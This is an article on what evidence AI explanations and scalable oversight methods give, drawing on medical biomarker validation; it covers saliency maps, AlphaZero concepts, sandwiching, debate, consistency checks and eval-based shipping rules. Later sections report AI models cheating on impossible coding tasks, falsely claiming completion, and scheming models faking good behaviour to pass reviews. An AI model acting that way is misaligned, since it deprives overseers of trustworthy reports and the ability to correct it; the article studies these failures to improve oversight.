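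Another weakness of reliabilism is that a good record can go out of date. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) imagine a model that correctly diagnoses more severe cancer in people who live near a toxic factory. After the factory closes, the risk falls, but the model keeps giving the same diagnoses. Surgeons then remove tumours that would never have become dangerous, and nobody notices because those patients seem to have been cured. Véliz and colleagues argue that only a randomised trial would reveal the overtreatment. But if doctors could see that the model used the patient's postcode, someone who knew about the factory might correct it immediately. The comparison with aspirin is also weaker than it looks, because aspirin works the same way every year, whereas many AI models change.

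Durán and Jongsma point out that adding an explanation to a black box doesn't solve this problem, because the explanation usually comes from another algorithm, which the overseer also needs a reason to believe. They do think transparency can add to the evidence that a model is reliable. They also separate trusting a prediction from acting on it. If a reliable model predicts that a premature baby will develop a dangerous infection, two doctors can both accept the prediction, yet one may give antibiotics at once while the other waits for symptoms because of the drugs' side effects.

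### Three things called an explanation

Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "explanation" for different things. The table shows what each might look like for a network that predicts sex from retinal photographs. The mechanism in the last row is invented.

| Kind of explanation | Example | What a person can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| A map of the areas that most affected the output | The optic disc is highlighted | Examine that area |
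| A named feature | Men's retinal blood vessels have more branches | Count branches in new photographs, without the network |
| A causal mechanism | A hormone affects how the vessels grow | Predict what happens when the hormone level changes |

### Saliency maps

A *saliency map* colours each part of an image according to how much it appears to affect the model's output. The simplest method calculates how much a slight change in each pixel would change the output. For a model with two inputs, f(x) = w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub>, the result is the two weights, w<sub>1</sub> and w<sub>2</sub>, so the explanation would be different if training had produced different weights.

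In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroys everything it has learned, and compared the maps before and after. A useful map should change a lot. In another test, they trained a network on shuffled labels, so there was nothing real to learn. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Adebayo and colleagues found that some methods, including guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced maps that did not depend on the network's weights or its training data.

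*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) explains that some maps, like the output of an edge detector, appear coherent but are unrelated to the model's decision. An edge detector run on a retinal photograph would trace the blood vessels. This could look convincing to an eye doctor, who would expect a good network to use roughly those features.

Those methods may have been judged too harshly. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of the test depends on the task. It used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the correct label. For trained networks, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and its maps looked different for a random network. Researchers still use the original test to check new methods, as *Disentangling Visual Transformers* does. Passing it shows that a map depends on what the network learned, but the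 map could still describe what the network learned incorrectly. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* also notes that researchers generally don't know what the correct map is.

Explanation methods can also disagree about the same prediction. *A Comprehensive Review of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computer Vision* applied three methods to a network that detects diabetic eye disease and got three different maps of one photograph. The map from Grad-CAM emphasised the optic disc and missed tiny bulges in the outer blood vessels, which can be an early sign of the disease. An overseer would need to know whether the network ignored the bulges or the map left them out, but couldn't tell from the map.

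Even an accurate saliency map shows only which parts of an image influenced the prediction. Google's maps for its sex predictions highlighted the optic disc in 78% of samples and the blood vessels in 71%, but a doctor examining a highlighted disc still has to guess whether its size, colour or edge matters. Highlighted blood vessels make the cardiac prediction seem medically sensible, but a network that only estimated the patient's age might highlight them too. *Cardiovascular Disease Risk Assessment from Retinal Fundus Images Using a CSP-ConvNext Model* concludes that saliency maps alone are not enough for clinical decisions.

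### Teaching people to recognise sex from a retina

Delavari and colleagues used such maps only as a source of ideas. They trained a network to predict sex from only 3,306 photographs, all of healthy eyes so that it could not rely on diseases more common in one sex. Its AUC was 0.66 on one test set and 0.73 on another. They then made saliency maps, and they altered photographs to shift the network's prediction toward "male" or "female". The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a more prominent optic disc. The team used these pictures to form 14 specific hypotheses, such as that men's vessels have more branches.

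They tested all 14 on 100 photographs not used in training, and nine held up. They then tested the nine on 400 more photographs, correcting for the number of tests, and five held up again. In men, the vessels were longer, had more branches and more branching points, and covered more of the upper outer retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

In the first round, vessels covered more of the whole retina in men, by 0.59 standard deviations, but in the second the difference was 0.007. Women had also seemed to have a larger vessel-free zone around the fovea. The fovea had been an obvious place to look, because Korot and colleagues found that accuracy dropped in eyes with foveal damage, but this difference disappeared in the second round too. *Insights into Systemic Disease through Retinal Imaging-Based Oculomics* warns that searching a model for hypotheses can lead to the kind of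 false discoveries that were common in early genetics, and recommends validating the hypotheses on separate data.

Four of the five surviving features describe the blood vessels, and the three that concern length and branching are closely related, so the five are not independent discoveries. They are also weak. The difference in branches between men and women shrank from 1.07 standard deviations to 0.27, so a randomly chosen man has more branches than a randomly chosen woman only about 58% of the time. All 500 photographs came from a Vancouver hospital that also supplied some of the training data, so the features still need testing elsewhere.

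The team then taught the features to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal images. Each person saw 100 pairs of photographs, one of a man's eye and one of a woman's, and tried to pick the man's. The training took about 15 minutes, with a short presentation followed by 50 practice pairs with the correct answers.

| Group | Correct before training | Correct after training |
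|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 65.9% |
| Non-experts | 52.0% | 66.2% |

AUC measures performance on this same task, so people's scores can be compared directly with the network's. People became about as accurate as the team's own network was on its weaker test set. Their scores were about a third of the way from chance to the 0.97 of Google's network, though on different photographs. The ophthalmologists' years of experience gave them no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this to research on sexing day-old chicks, a notoriously hard skill that novices learned quickly once someone explained a simple feature to look for.

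The study had no group that practiced without the presentation, so some of the improvement may have come from cues people picked up on their own. The teaching result is therefore weaker evidence for the named features than the measurements are.

The saliency maps came from Guided Grad-CAM, one of the methods that had failed the randomisation test. That failure matters less here because an unreliable map can still suggest a true hypothesis, and the hypotheses were tested on new photographs. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025) has since combined networks and explanation tools to study whether diabetic eye disease looks different in men and women, using 2,967 photographs from groups matched for age, ethnicity and severity.

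### Teaching grandmasters from AlphaZero

AI is superhuman at predicting sex only because nobody had needed to learn how. Chess is a harder test, since people have studied it for centuries. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract ideas from the program that grandmasters didn't have.

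They represented a concept as a list of weights, v, applied to the network's internal numbers for a chess position, z. To find one, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. They looked for the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their absolute values, that satisfied

v · z<sub>t</sub> (preferred line) ≥ v · z<sub>t</sub> (rejected line) at every step t.

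The weighted total is therefore at least as high throughout the preferred line. Keeping the weights small tends to set most of them to zero, which removes irrelevant information.

Schut and colleagues found many candidate concepts in AlphaZero, but discarded 97.6% of them because an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero either already knew the concept or could not learn it from examples. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest because patterns in human games described those concepts about as well as, or better than, patterns in AlphaZero's own games.

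Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. They solved puzzles based on three or four concepts each, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

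Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, but the published counts imply at least 0.3. The gain is therefore less certain than it appears, though it is still unlikely to be luck alone.

The grandmasters may have learned something more general than the concepts. After seeing a dozen strange solutions, a strong player might simply start looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think players at this level are less susceptible to it. When they taught the weaker version of AlphaZero, they controlled for this well by also training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which improved it much less. They did not run an equivalent control with the grandmasters.

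The study also counted a puzzle as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move. It therefore measured how well grandmasters learned to predict the machine, not how well they learned to tell when it was wrong. This hardly matters in chess, because AlphaZero has proved its strength by winning games. An overseer of a medical or legal system might have no such proof, and experts trained this way could become more likely to agree with the system's mistakes.

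The concepts remain hard to describe. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, provoking Black to advance a pawn, then retreated to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough that White could later give up its queen and still come out ahead. Schut and colleagues can explain this puzzle move by move, but they say it isn't clear exactly what it has in common with the other puzzles that illustrate the same concept.

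Stronger systems may be even harder to describe in human terms. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect familiar ideas, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50–65% accuracy in the deeper layers that drive its better play.

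### How much is a plausible story worth?

Regulators count biological plausibility in a biomarker's favour, but the surrogates that failed were plausible too. Cardiologists had a sensible theory for why suppressing extra heartbeats would save lives, but in the CAST trial more people died on the drugs than on placebo. Researchers also had reasons to expect beta-carotene to prevent lung cancer, but a trial in smokers and others at high risk found more cases among those who took it.

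Plausibility is weak evidence because experts can usually think of a mechanism after seeing a result. Suppose they could find a convincing story for 90% of real patterns and 60% of shortcuts. If an overseer thought a pattern was 50% likely to be real, a convincing story should raise that to only 60%. If experts could explain just 10% of shortcuts, it would rise to 90%. The value of a convincing story therefore depends on how often the same experts would have explained a false result equally well, which people rarely check. Overseers could check this by giving the experts a mixture of real and invented findings and asking them to explain each one.

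A mechanism is more useful once someone has tested it separately, because it can then help an overseer judge where a pattern will stop working. If a cardiac score measured stiff arteries, it should fail in patients whose heart disease has another cause. But even a well-tested mechanism describes only one causal path. The genetic and animal evidence behind torcetrapib could not have ruled out that the drug would also raise blood pressure.

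### When an explanation adds evidence

An explanation adds evidence when it leads to a new prediction that could turn out to be false and that people can test without the model. The claim that men's retinas have more branching vessels meets this standard. So does the claim that White's queen sacrifice works only if Black's pawn has advanced, since anyone can play out both positions. The claim that the network used the optic disc doesn't meet it, because it is about the network. It may help a developer find a fault, but it gives a doctor no independent reason to believe the network's answer.

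The clearest recent medical example is the slurred wave from the Swedish ECG study. Anyone can measure it on an ordinary trace, and it predicted dangerous rhythms in American patients, though only weakly. Changxin Lai, a biomedical engineer who reviewed the study, told Scientific American that generations of cardiologists had examined ECGs carefully and that the finding was new knowledge extracted from an AI model.

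For some tasks, the explanation can make a single answer checkable. If a language model answers that a company broke the law and cites a payment on a particular page, an expert can read that page in a few minutes. But the expert would have to go through all the records to confirm an answer that the company broke no law.

A tested feature also supports only the part of a prediction that it accounts for. Suppose doctors learn to recognise the slurred wave, and the network then gives a high risk score to a patient whose trace doesn't have it. The network may have detected another real sign of risk, or it may be wrong. The doctors can't use the wave to tell which, so for this patient they can rely only on the network's track record.

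## What evidence do today's oversight methods provide?

The Swedish ECG network has a track record because deaths eventually appear in public records. A language model that interprets contracts or reviews safety plans may never have one. Scalable oversight methods are meant for such systems, but researchers have mostly tested them on questions with known answers.

### Non-experts and hidden answers

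In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a kind of experiment now known as *sandwiching*. Researchers choose a task at which an AI model is better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts use an oversight method to try to get good answers from the model without the experts' help, and the experts then score the results. The non-experts are in roughly the position everyone would be in with a superhuman system, except that experts can check their answers afterwards.

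*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested the simplest possible method, letting people chat with the model. It used existing answer keys in place of experts. One task used exam questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects. The other used questions about 5,000-word stories, which participants had only five minutes to read. People who could chat with the model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did without it.

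These results cover only eight people. The team recruited five for each of the two tasks but excluded the best performer in each group, because those two beat the model without help and so didn't count as non-experts.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data and found that, on the exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. This may be because harder questions lead to longer conversations. The pattern also fits people answering the questions they know and copying the model on the rest, which takes no skill at oversight.

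Suppose a model gets 75 of 100 questions right, and a person knows the answers to 20 of the 100, 15 that the model gets right and 5 that it gets wrong. She answers her 20 and copies the model on the other 80, of which it gets 60 right. Together they score 80, which beats the model alone, even though she can't judge any answer she didn't already know. Once the model knows everything she knows, she adds nothing to the score.

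Recchia and colleagues ran an experiment with 192 people, using specialist questions that a version of GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. Half the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before chatting with it. This improved their accuracy when the model was wrong, but not overall. In a second study, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them, even in the wrong ones. An oversight method therefore has to beat simply believing the model, and many experiments don't check whether it does.

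In biomarker terms, sandwiching is clinical validation of an oversight method, because it compares the method's results with a reference standard. It supports a narrow context of use, limited to the people and model tested and to questions that experts can answer. Researchers have since moved to more realistic tasks. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) has non-experts direct a model that writes software, and measures how far the result falls short of what expert supervision would achieve.

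*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy on questions too broad for any one expert, using experts who can only rule out wrong answers. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient, for example, may still be able to rule out heart disease. Suppose there are five possible diagnoses and, for each patient, an expert rules out one of the four wrong ones at random. The model's wrong answers will match the excluded diagnosis a quarter of the time, and its correct answers never will, so if it picks the excluded diagnosis for 5% of patients, it must be wrong for about 20% of them. In practice, experts will probably rule out whatever is easiest to exclude. If the model's mistakes tend to be diagnoses that are harder to exclude, this method will overestimate its accuracy.

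### Training on easy cases

Another approach is to train a model where people can check the answers and hope that it behaves equally well where they can't. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* using *reward models*, which predict which of two responses better follows an instruction. They built 69 pairs of datasets, then trained models on one dataset in each pair and tested them on the other.

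Some of the results looked very good. A reward model trained on easy visual puzzles was right on 75% of much harder ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Another, trained only to judge answers to Python programming questions, was 84% accurate at judging answers to American history questions.

The team then wrote test cases in which following the instruction conflicted with sounding like ordinary internet text. In a simplified example, the instruction asks for the name of an animal that barks and forbids capital letters, but mentions that an answer in capitals would earn $100. Reward models often preferred the answer in capitals, presumably because most people writing on the internet would want the $100. The team concluded that the models were scoring responses partly on how natural they sounded. The move from Python to history didn't expose this shortcut because good answers sound natural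 in both subjects. On six of the 15 hardest pairs, even the best training methods did as poorly as guessing or worse.

Collin Burns and colleagues studied a related idea in 2023, *weak-to-strong generalisation*. They trained a strong model on labels from a weaker model, which stands in for a human supervisor, and asked whether the strong model would outperform its teacher. Their measure is the *performance gap recovered*:

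gap recovered = (strong model taught by weak model − weak model) ÷ (strong model taught with correct answers − weak model)

If a weak model scores 60%, a student trained on its answers scores 75%, and the same student would have scored 80% if trained on correct answers, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 points, or 75% of the gap. Researchers need the correct answers to calculate this, so they can't calculate it for tasks whose answers humans can't verify, which are the tasks that motivate the work. Researchers still use the measure, and *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents now do research aimed at raising scores on it.

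### Debate

In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two copies of a model argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. The hope is that every false argument has a flaw and the opponent will point it out, so the judge only has to assess that flaw.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that debate often failed to beat simple baselines in the first reading-comprehension experiments. Researchers later compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) summarises several studies in which judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy.

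Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, though, because a judge who always agrees with the consultant is right only half the time, while one who always agreed with a good model would usually be right. Recchia and colleagues point out that when the model can choose which answer to defend, even this simple arrangement is difficult to beat reliably.

The best recent evidence for debate comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), an experiment that controlled for judges who already knew the answer. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it, a statistically significant gain. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value for that rise is 1.0, so it is no real evidence of a benefit. When weaker AI models acted as judges, debate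 sometimes made them more accurate and sometimes less.

An overseer should care most about how the results change as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, who measured oversight in four games at different skill gaps between overseer and AI. For a given gap, debate had the highest success rate of the methods tested, but every method did worse as the AI got stronger.

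Some researchers are changing the rules to make the judge's task easier. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution*, the models work together to reduce their dispute to a simpler point that the judge can verify. Zhang and colleagues ask when a series of small checks can put a mathematical limit on the chance of accepting a false claim.

In one example, an AI system claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser can check randomly chosen requirements against fixed records, and the AI can't know in advance which ones she will pick. If a bad schedule broke at least a tenth of its 1,000 requirements, 29 random checks would miss the problem less than 5% of the time, since 0.9 multiplied by itself 29 times is about 0.047. This result doesn't depend on how persuasive the AI is or on whether the schedule resembles earlier ones. But if the schedule had a single conflict, the same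 29 checks would miss it 97% of the time. The organiser may also make mistakes, and the method can account for them only if somebody can say how often they happen. Many important claims, such as that a new AI model is safe, don't break down into requirements that anyone can look up.

### Checks that need no answer key

An overseer can sometimes tell that a model is wrong without knowing the right answer. If a network gives a patient a 10% chance of a heart attack within two years and an 8% chance within five, at least one of those predictions must be wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general test. They look for inputs related in a way that guarantees a relation between the true answers, then check whether the model's outputs have that same relation.

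Researchers tested the consistency of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human. It rates each position from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). When a position has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who is winning, so the rating should stay the same. In 200,000 such positions, the rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. The program therefore badly misjudged roughly 180 positions, and a beginner could see that something was wrong. Giving the program eight times as much search cut the number of failures to between a third and a seventh of the original number. Searching deliberately for bad positions found up to nine times as many as random sampling did.

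Language models of the time did worse. GPT-4 predicted that sporting records would get worse in some years, which is impossible. GPT-3.5 sometimes gave answers more favorable to granting a suspect bail after the researchers added crimes to the suspect's history.

Consistency checks can be run on cases for which nobody has answers, so a failed check is strong evidence against a model's predictions. Passing is only weak evidence for them, because predictions can be consistent but wrong, like the readings of a thermometer stuck at 37 degrees. The nearest equivalent for a biomarker is the repeatability part of analytical validation.

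#### Asking a second model

Overseers can also compare models with one another. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have one model answer a question and then measure how surprising a second model finds the answer. Language models assign a probability to each *token*, a word or piece of a word, and the measure of surprise is called perplexity:

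perplexity = exp(−average log probability of the answer's tokens)

If an answer has two tokens and the second model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the answer's perplexity is 10. If the model gave both tokens probabilities close to 1, the perplexity would also be close to 1.

On MMLU, this measure distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an average AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The second model can therefore catch some mistakes that the first makes confidently. On school mathematics problems, the advantage was small, 0.62 against 0.58. Having the second model solve each problem and comparing the two answers raised the AUC to about 0.90, but this takes more computing.

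The method failed when the two models had similar gaps in their knowledge. For one pair answering trivia questions, its AUC was 0.42, which is worse than guessing, while the first model's own uncertainty scored 0.85. In every pair, the second model was at least as accurate as the first, so the experiments did not test the usual oversight problem of checking a strong model with a weaker one.

Checking a model's answers with a second model is like running a second blood test for the same disease. Its value depends on whether the two make different mistakes. Suppose two models each get 90% of yes-or-no questions right. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of questions, and only about 1.2% of the agreed answers are wrong. If they make exactly the same errors, 10% of the agreed answers are wrong, but the models always agree, which looks more reassuring to an overseer who has no answer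 key.

### From known answers to unknown ones

All this evidence comes from questions with known answers, except for consistency failures and random checks of the kind Zhang and colleagues describe. To use the methods on questions without known answers, an overseer has to assume that a method's verdicts are related to the truth in the same way for both kinds of question. Each method has its own version of this assumption.

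| Method | What has to hold when nobody knows the answer | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sandwiching | People still notice the model's errors on questions that experts can't answer | Their advantage over simply believing the model shrinks as the questions get harder |
| Training on easy cases | The model learned the intended rule, not another that gives the same answers on easy cases | It fails on cases where the two rules conflict |
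| Debate | True claims remain easier to defend than false ones | Judges become less accurate as the debaters improve |
| Consistency checks | Models that pass are usually right | Later outcomes show that consistent answers are wrong about as often as others |
| Model disagreement | The models make different errors | They give the same wrong answer more often than independent errors would produce |

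Some of this contrary evidence already exists. Clymer and colleagues' reward models failed when the rules conflicted, and in the games that Engels and colleagues studied, oversight succeeded less often as the AI got stronger. These findings are a reason not to assume that a success rate measured today will hold for a more capable model, though they don't show that the methods are useless.

An overseer can look for such trends before relying on a method. If judges using debate are right on 90% of easy questions, 80% of medium ones and 70% of hard ones, it would be rash to expect 70% on even harder ones. Overseers can also record a method's verdicts on questions that nobody can answer yet, such as forecasting questions, and score them once the answers are known.

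### When can a test score replace a live trial?

Most of these experiments provide individual-level evidence because they test whether a verdict on one answer is correct. Developers also use AI judges to decide whether a change to a system is an improvement, which calls for trial-level evidence. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies the statistics of surrogate endpoints to this problem.

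Schultzberg works at Spotify. Teams there, as at many technology companies, can try a change in an *A/B test*, a randomised trial in which some users get the new version and others the old one. These tests take time, so developers would like to rely on *evals*, automatic tests they can run before release. His main example is an AI agent for customer support. In the eval, an AI judge decides whether each reply resolves the customer's problem. The outcome that matters is whether the problem is actually solved, without a human taking over or the customer coming back within seven days.

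He distinguishes four claims that people might mean by calling an eval valid.

| Level | Claim | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The AI judge agrees with people about individual replies | Human labels |
| Cross-system | The eval ranks different models as people would | Benchmark scores compared with people's preferences |
| Unit | For each user, a change affects the outcome only through the score | Score and outcome measured on the same user |
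| Trial | Changes that raise the score also improve the outcome | Pairs of effects from many past changes |

Developers usually check the first two, but the decision to release a change depends on the fourth. The third is Prentice's independence criterion, and Schultzberg proves that it neither implies the fourth nor follows from it. In one case he constructs, every change affects users only through the score, but whether a higher score helps or hurts them varies randomly from change to change. The eval result therefore doesn't help developers decide whether to release the next change.

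#### Noise can hide a good eval

A company can estimate the trial-level relationship from its records, using one pair of effects for each past change. But both effects are noisy, because the eval covers a limited number of tasks and the A/B test a limited number of users. Noise makes the relationship look weaker than it is. How much weaker depends on the reliability of each measurement:

reliability = variance of the true effects ÷ (variance of the true effects + variance of the noise)

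In Schultzberg's example, the true eval effects have a variance of 4 and the noise adds 1, so the reliability is 4/5, or 0.8. The true effects on customers have a variance of 0.09 and the noise adds another 0.09, so the reliability is 0.5. If the true R² is 0.6, the company will find

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

and might abandon a useful eval. The remedy is to estimate the noise in each measurement and subtract its variance before calculating R². In simulations with 200 past changes, this removed most of the error.

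The correction can also overstate R² if the company ran A/B tests only on changes that had already done well on the eval. The eval effects in its records will then cover a narrow range, and subtracting the noise can remove too much variation. In one of Schultzberg's examples, the corrected R² is 1, a perfect score, when the true value is 0.6.

A biased AI judge can make an improvement look like a loss. Suppose a change raises the share of good replies by 2 points, to 65%. The judge normally recognises 90% of good replies and 95% of bad ones, but it recognises only 87% of good replies in the new version's style. Without that bias, the measured gain would be 1.7 points. The bias lowers the new version's score by 3% of 65, or 1.95 points, so the eval shows a loss of 0.25 points. Running the eval on more tasks would not remove the bias, and would make the company more confident in the wrong result.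 To detect the bias, people have to label replies from both versions.

#### Ship, test or kill

Schultzberg's rule sorts proposed changes by the risk of being wrong about whether they help customers. The company *ships* a change without an A/B test if there is at most a 10% chance that it fails to help. It *kills* a change if there is at most a 10% chance that it would have helped. It runs an A/B test on all other changes.

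In the example, past changes raised the eval score by 0.5 points on average and the rate of solved problems by 0.05 points, and each extra point on the eval predicts about 0.093 points more on the outcome. A new change that raises the eval by 2.94 points therefore has a predicted benefit of

0.05 + 0.093 × (2.94 − 0.5) ≈ 0.28 points,

with a standard deviation of about 0.22. The chance that the real effect is zero or negative is then 10%, so 2.94 is the threshold for shipping. It is the counterpart of the surrogate threshold effect for drugs. The threshold for killing a change is a fall of 3.02 points. The rule ships 14% of changes, kills 6% and sends the other 80% to a live test, so even a fairly good eval replaces only a fifth of the trials.

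The guarantee holds only if the next change is of the same kind as the past ones. Schultzberg constructs an example with two kinds of change. The eval predicts nothing within either kind, but one kind tends to do better on both measures, so pooling them gives an R² of 0.81. A company should therefore decide what counts as the same kind of change before looking at the results. The 10% limit also assumes that effects follow a normal distribution. In a simulation where one change in five followed a weaker relationship, about 26% of the shipped changes failed to help.

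#### A rule that hides its own failures

Once the company starts using the rule, it stops running A/B tests on the changes it ships, so it no longer learns whether they help. It still gets results for the changes in the middle, but these can look normal even when the relationship no longer holds at the top.

Schultzberg simulated a case in which large gains on the eval stopped producing gains for customers. The share of shipped changes that failed to help rose to 31%, about three times the promised limit. A statistical alarm that monitored only the continuing A/B tests went off in 1.7% of runs. When the company instead ran live tests on a random 40% of the changes it would otherwise have shipped without a live test, the alarm went off in 96% of runs, typically three or four review periods after the problem began. These audits serve the same purpose as the confirmatory trials that the FDA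 requires after accelerated approval, but they continue indefinitely.

#### The Upworthy headlines

Schultzberg tried the method on real experiments from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article on randomly chosen readers. An AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated from 0 to 100 how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. The outcome was how often people clicked. After exclusions, 183 independent headline changes remained.

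The corrected R² was 0.023. Noise can't explain this poor result, because both measurements were fairly precise, with reliabilities of 0.93 and 0.74. Under the rule, a new headline could have shipped without a live test only if its rating rose by 134 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale, so all 183 went to a live test.

This shows that the rule can reject a bad surrogate, but it provides little evidence about evals in general. The judge was rating clarity, and a headline that withholds its point may well get more clicks. A judge asked to predict clicks might have done better. Changing a headline is also a much simpler intervention than retraining a model.

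Schultzberg's method needs a record of real outcomes. A support agent's customers supply these within a week, but an overseer can't collect them for questions whose correct answers never become known.

### Errors that reviewers miss

Any review process leaves behind the errors that reviewers are worst at finding. Suppose an AI system makes 50 mistakes of a kind that reviewers catch 90% of the time and 50 of a kind they catch 10% of the time. After review, 5 of the first kind and 45 of the second remain. A second review by reviewers with the same weakness would catch only four or five of those 45.

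Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, think this could undermine a popular plan for making advanced AI safe, in which AI agents do more and more of the research into keeping the next generation of AI under control. People then combine the results into an estimate of the risk that the next model is *scheming*, which means pursuing a hidden objective. They argue that the plan could fail even if the agents don't want to deceive anyone, because some of the work requires judgements on which even experts are systematically wrong, such as how much a laboratory test reveals about behaviour in the real world. If developers also train the agents on reviewers' approval, the remaining mistakes will be the ones that reviewers tend to approve. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would, which reviewers won't know to look for. The paper's example is an agent that names a test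 for scheming "scheming_test.py", where the model under test might see it.

The paper also argues that the remaining errors will be correlated, because copies of one model share the same training and the human reviewers share biases. Suppose ten studies all conclude that a model is safe, and each had a 30% chance of reaching that conclusion if the model were dangerous. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten would clear a dangerous model is about 6 in a million. But if there is a 5% chance that they all rest on the same false assumption, which would lead them to clear any model, that chance rises to about 5%, and an eleventh study of the same kind would barely reduce it. Debate helps a judge assess one chain of reasoning, but it has no good way to combine many uncertain results that may fail together.

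Bowkis and colleagues argue for this but don't test it experimentally, and they don't measure how strongly errors cluster or correlate. They cite developers' own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task in 29% of samples. They acknowledge that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, but figures like these would omit the errors that are hard to catch.

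#### Judging the process as well as the answer

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful, partly because he thinks reviewers don't have to rely on the answer alone. He distinguishes *output-focused* evaluation, which examines the work, from *process-focused* evaluation, which examines whatever produced it. A reader who can't follow a physics textbook can still check whether its authors are respected and whether other physicists reviewed it. Similarly, a manager who couldn't find a bug that an employee hid on purpose may still have good reason to believe that the employee isn't hiding any.

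For an AI system, evidence about the process includes its behaviour on easier tasks and what researchers can learn about its internal workings. If people can check physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. Success is some evidence that a model would also handle the step to level 3. Like any extrapolation, this can fail, but it can support an answer that nobody could assess directly. Carlsmith also thinks companies will work hard on these problems for commercial reasons, because they need to evaluate AI work in biology and engineering too.

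He sets a lower target than supervising a superhuman researcher. He wants AI systems that do safety research as well as the best human experts, whose work other humans can at least partly judge. He is most optimistic about research that people can check by experiment or mathematics. He wants AI systems to do a lot of this research first, including research on how to evaluate the other kinds. He is less confident about conceptual questions, which people have often failed to agree on.

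Bowkis and colleagues would accept much of this, but they doubt that the easier tasks will reveal enough. A model trained to predict the results of existing honesty tests learns about those tests, so its success is misleading if they measure honesty badly. Later experiments would expose such a mistake in most sciences, but developers of advanced AI might discover it only after releasing a dangerous model. Carlsmith agrees that mistakes in safety research could be much more harmful than mistakes in other fields, and that a scheming model could fake good behaviour on the easier tasks.

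Part of the disagreement can be tested experimentally. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving AI agents research problems that humans solved after the agents' training data ended, so they can't have memorised the solutions. Non-experts would review the agents' work, and researchers would compare their verdicts with the known results. If the reviewers kept approving the same wrong conclusions from different models, that would support the paper's warning about correlated errors. If they caught most of the mistakes, even as the problems got harder, Carlsmith's optimism would seem better justified.

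## What changes when the model is trained against the check?

Probably the largest difference between AI outputs and medical biomarkers is that developers often train a model on the same kind of score that they later use as evidence that it works. The model can therefore learn to exploit flaws in the score, whereas a patient's body will not adapt to exploit a flaw in a cholesterol test, however often the doctor repeats it.

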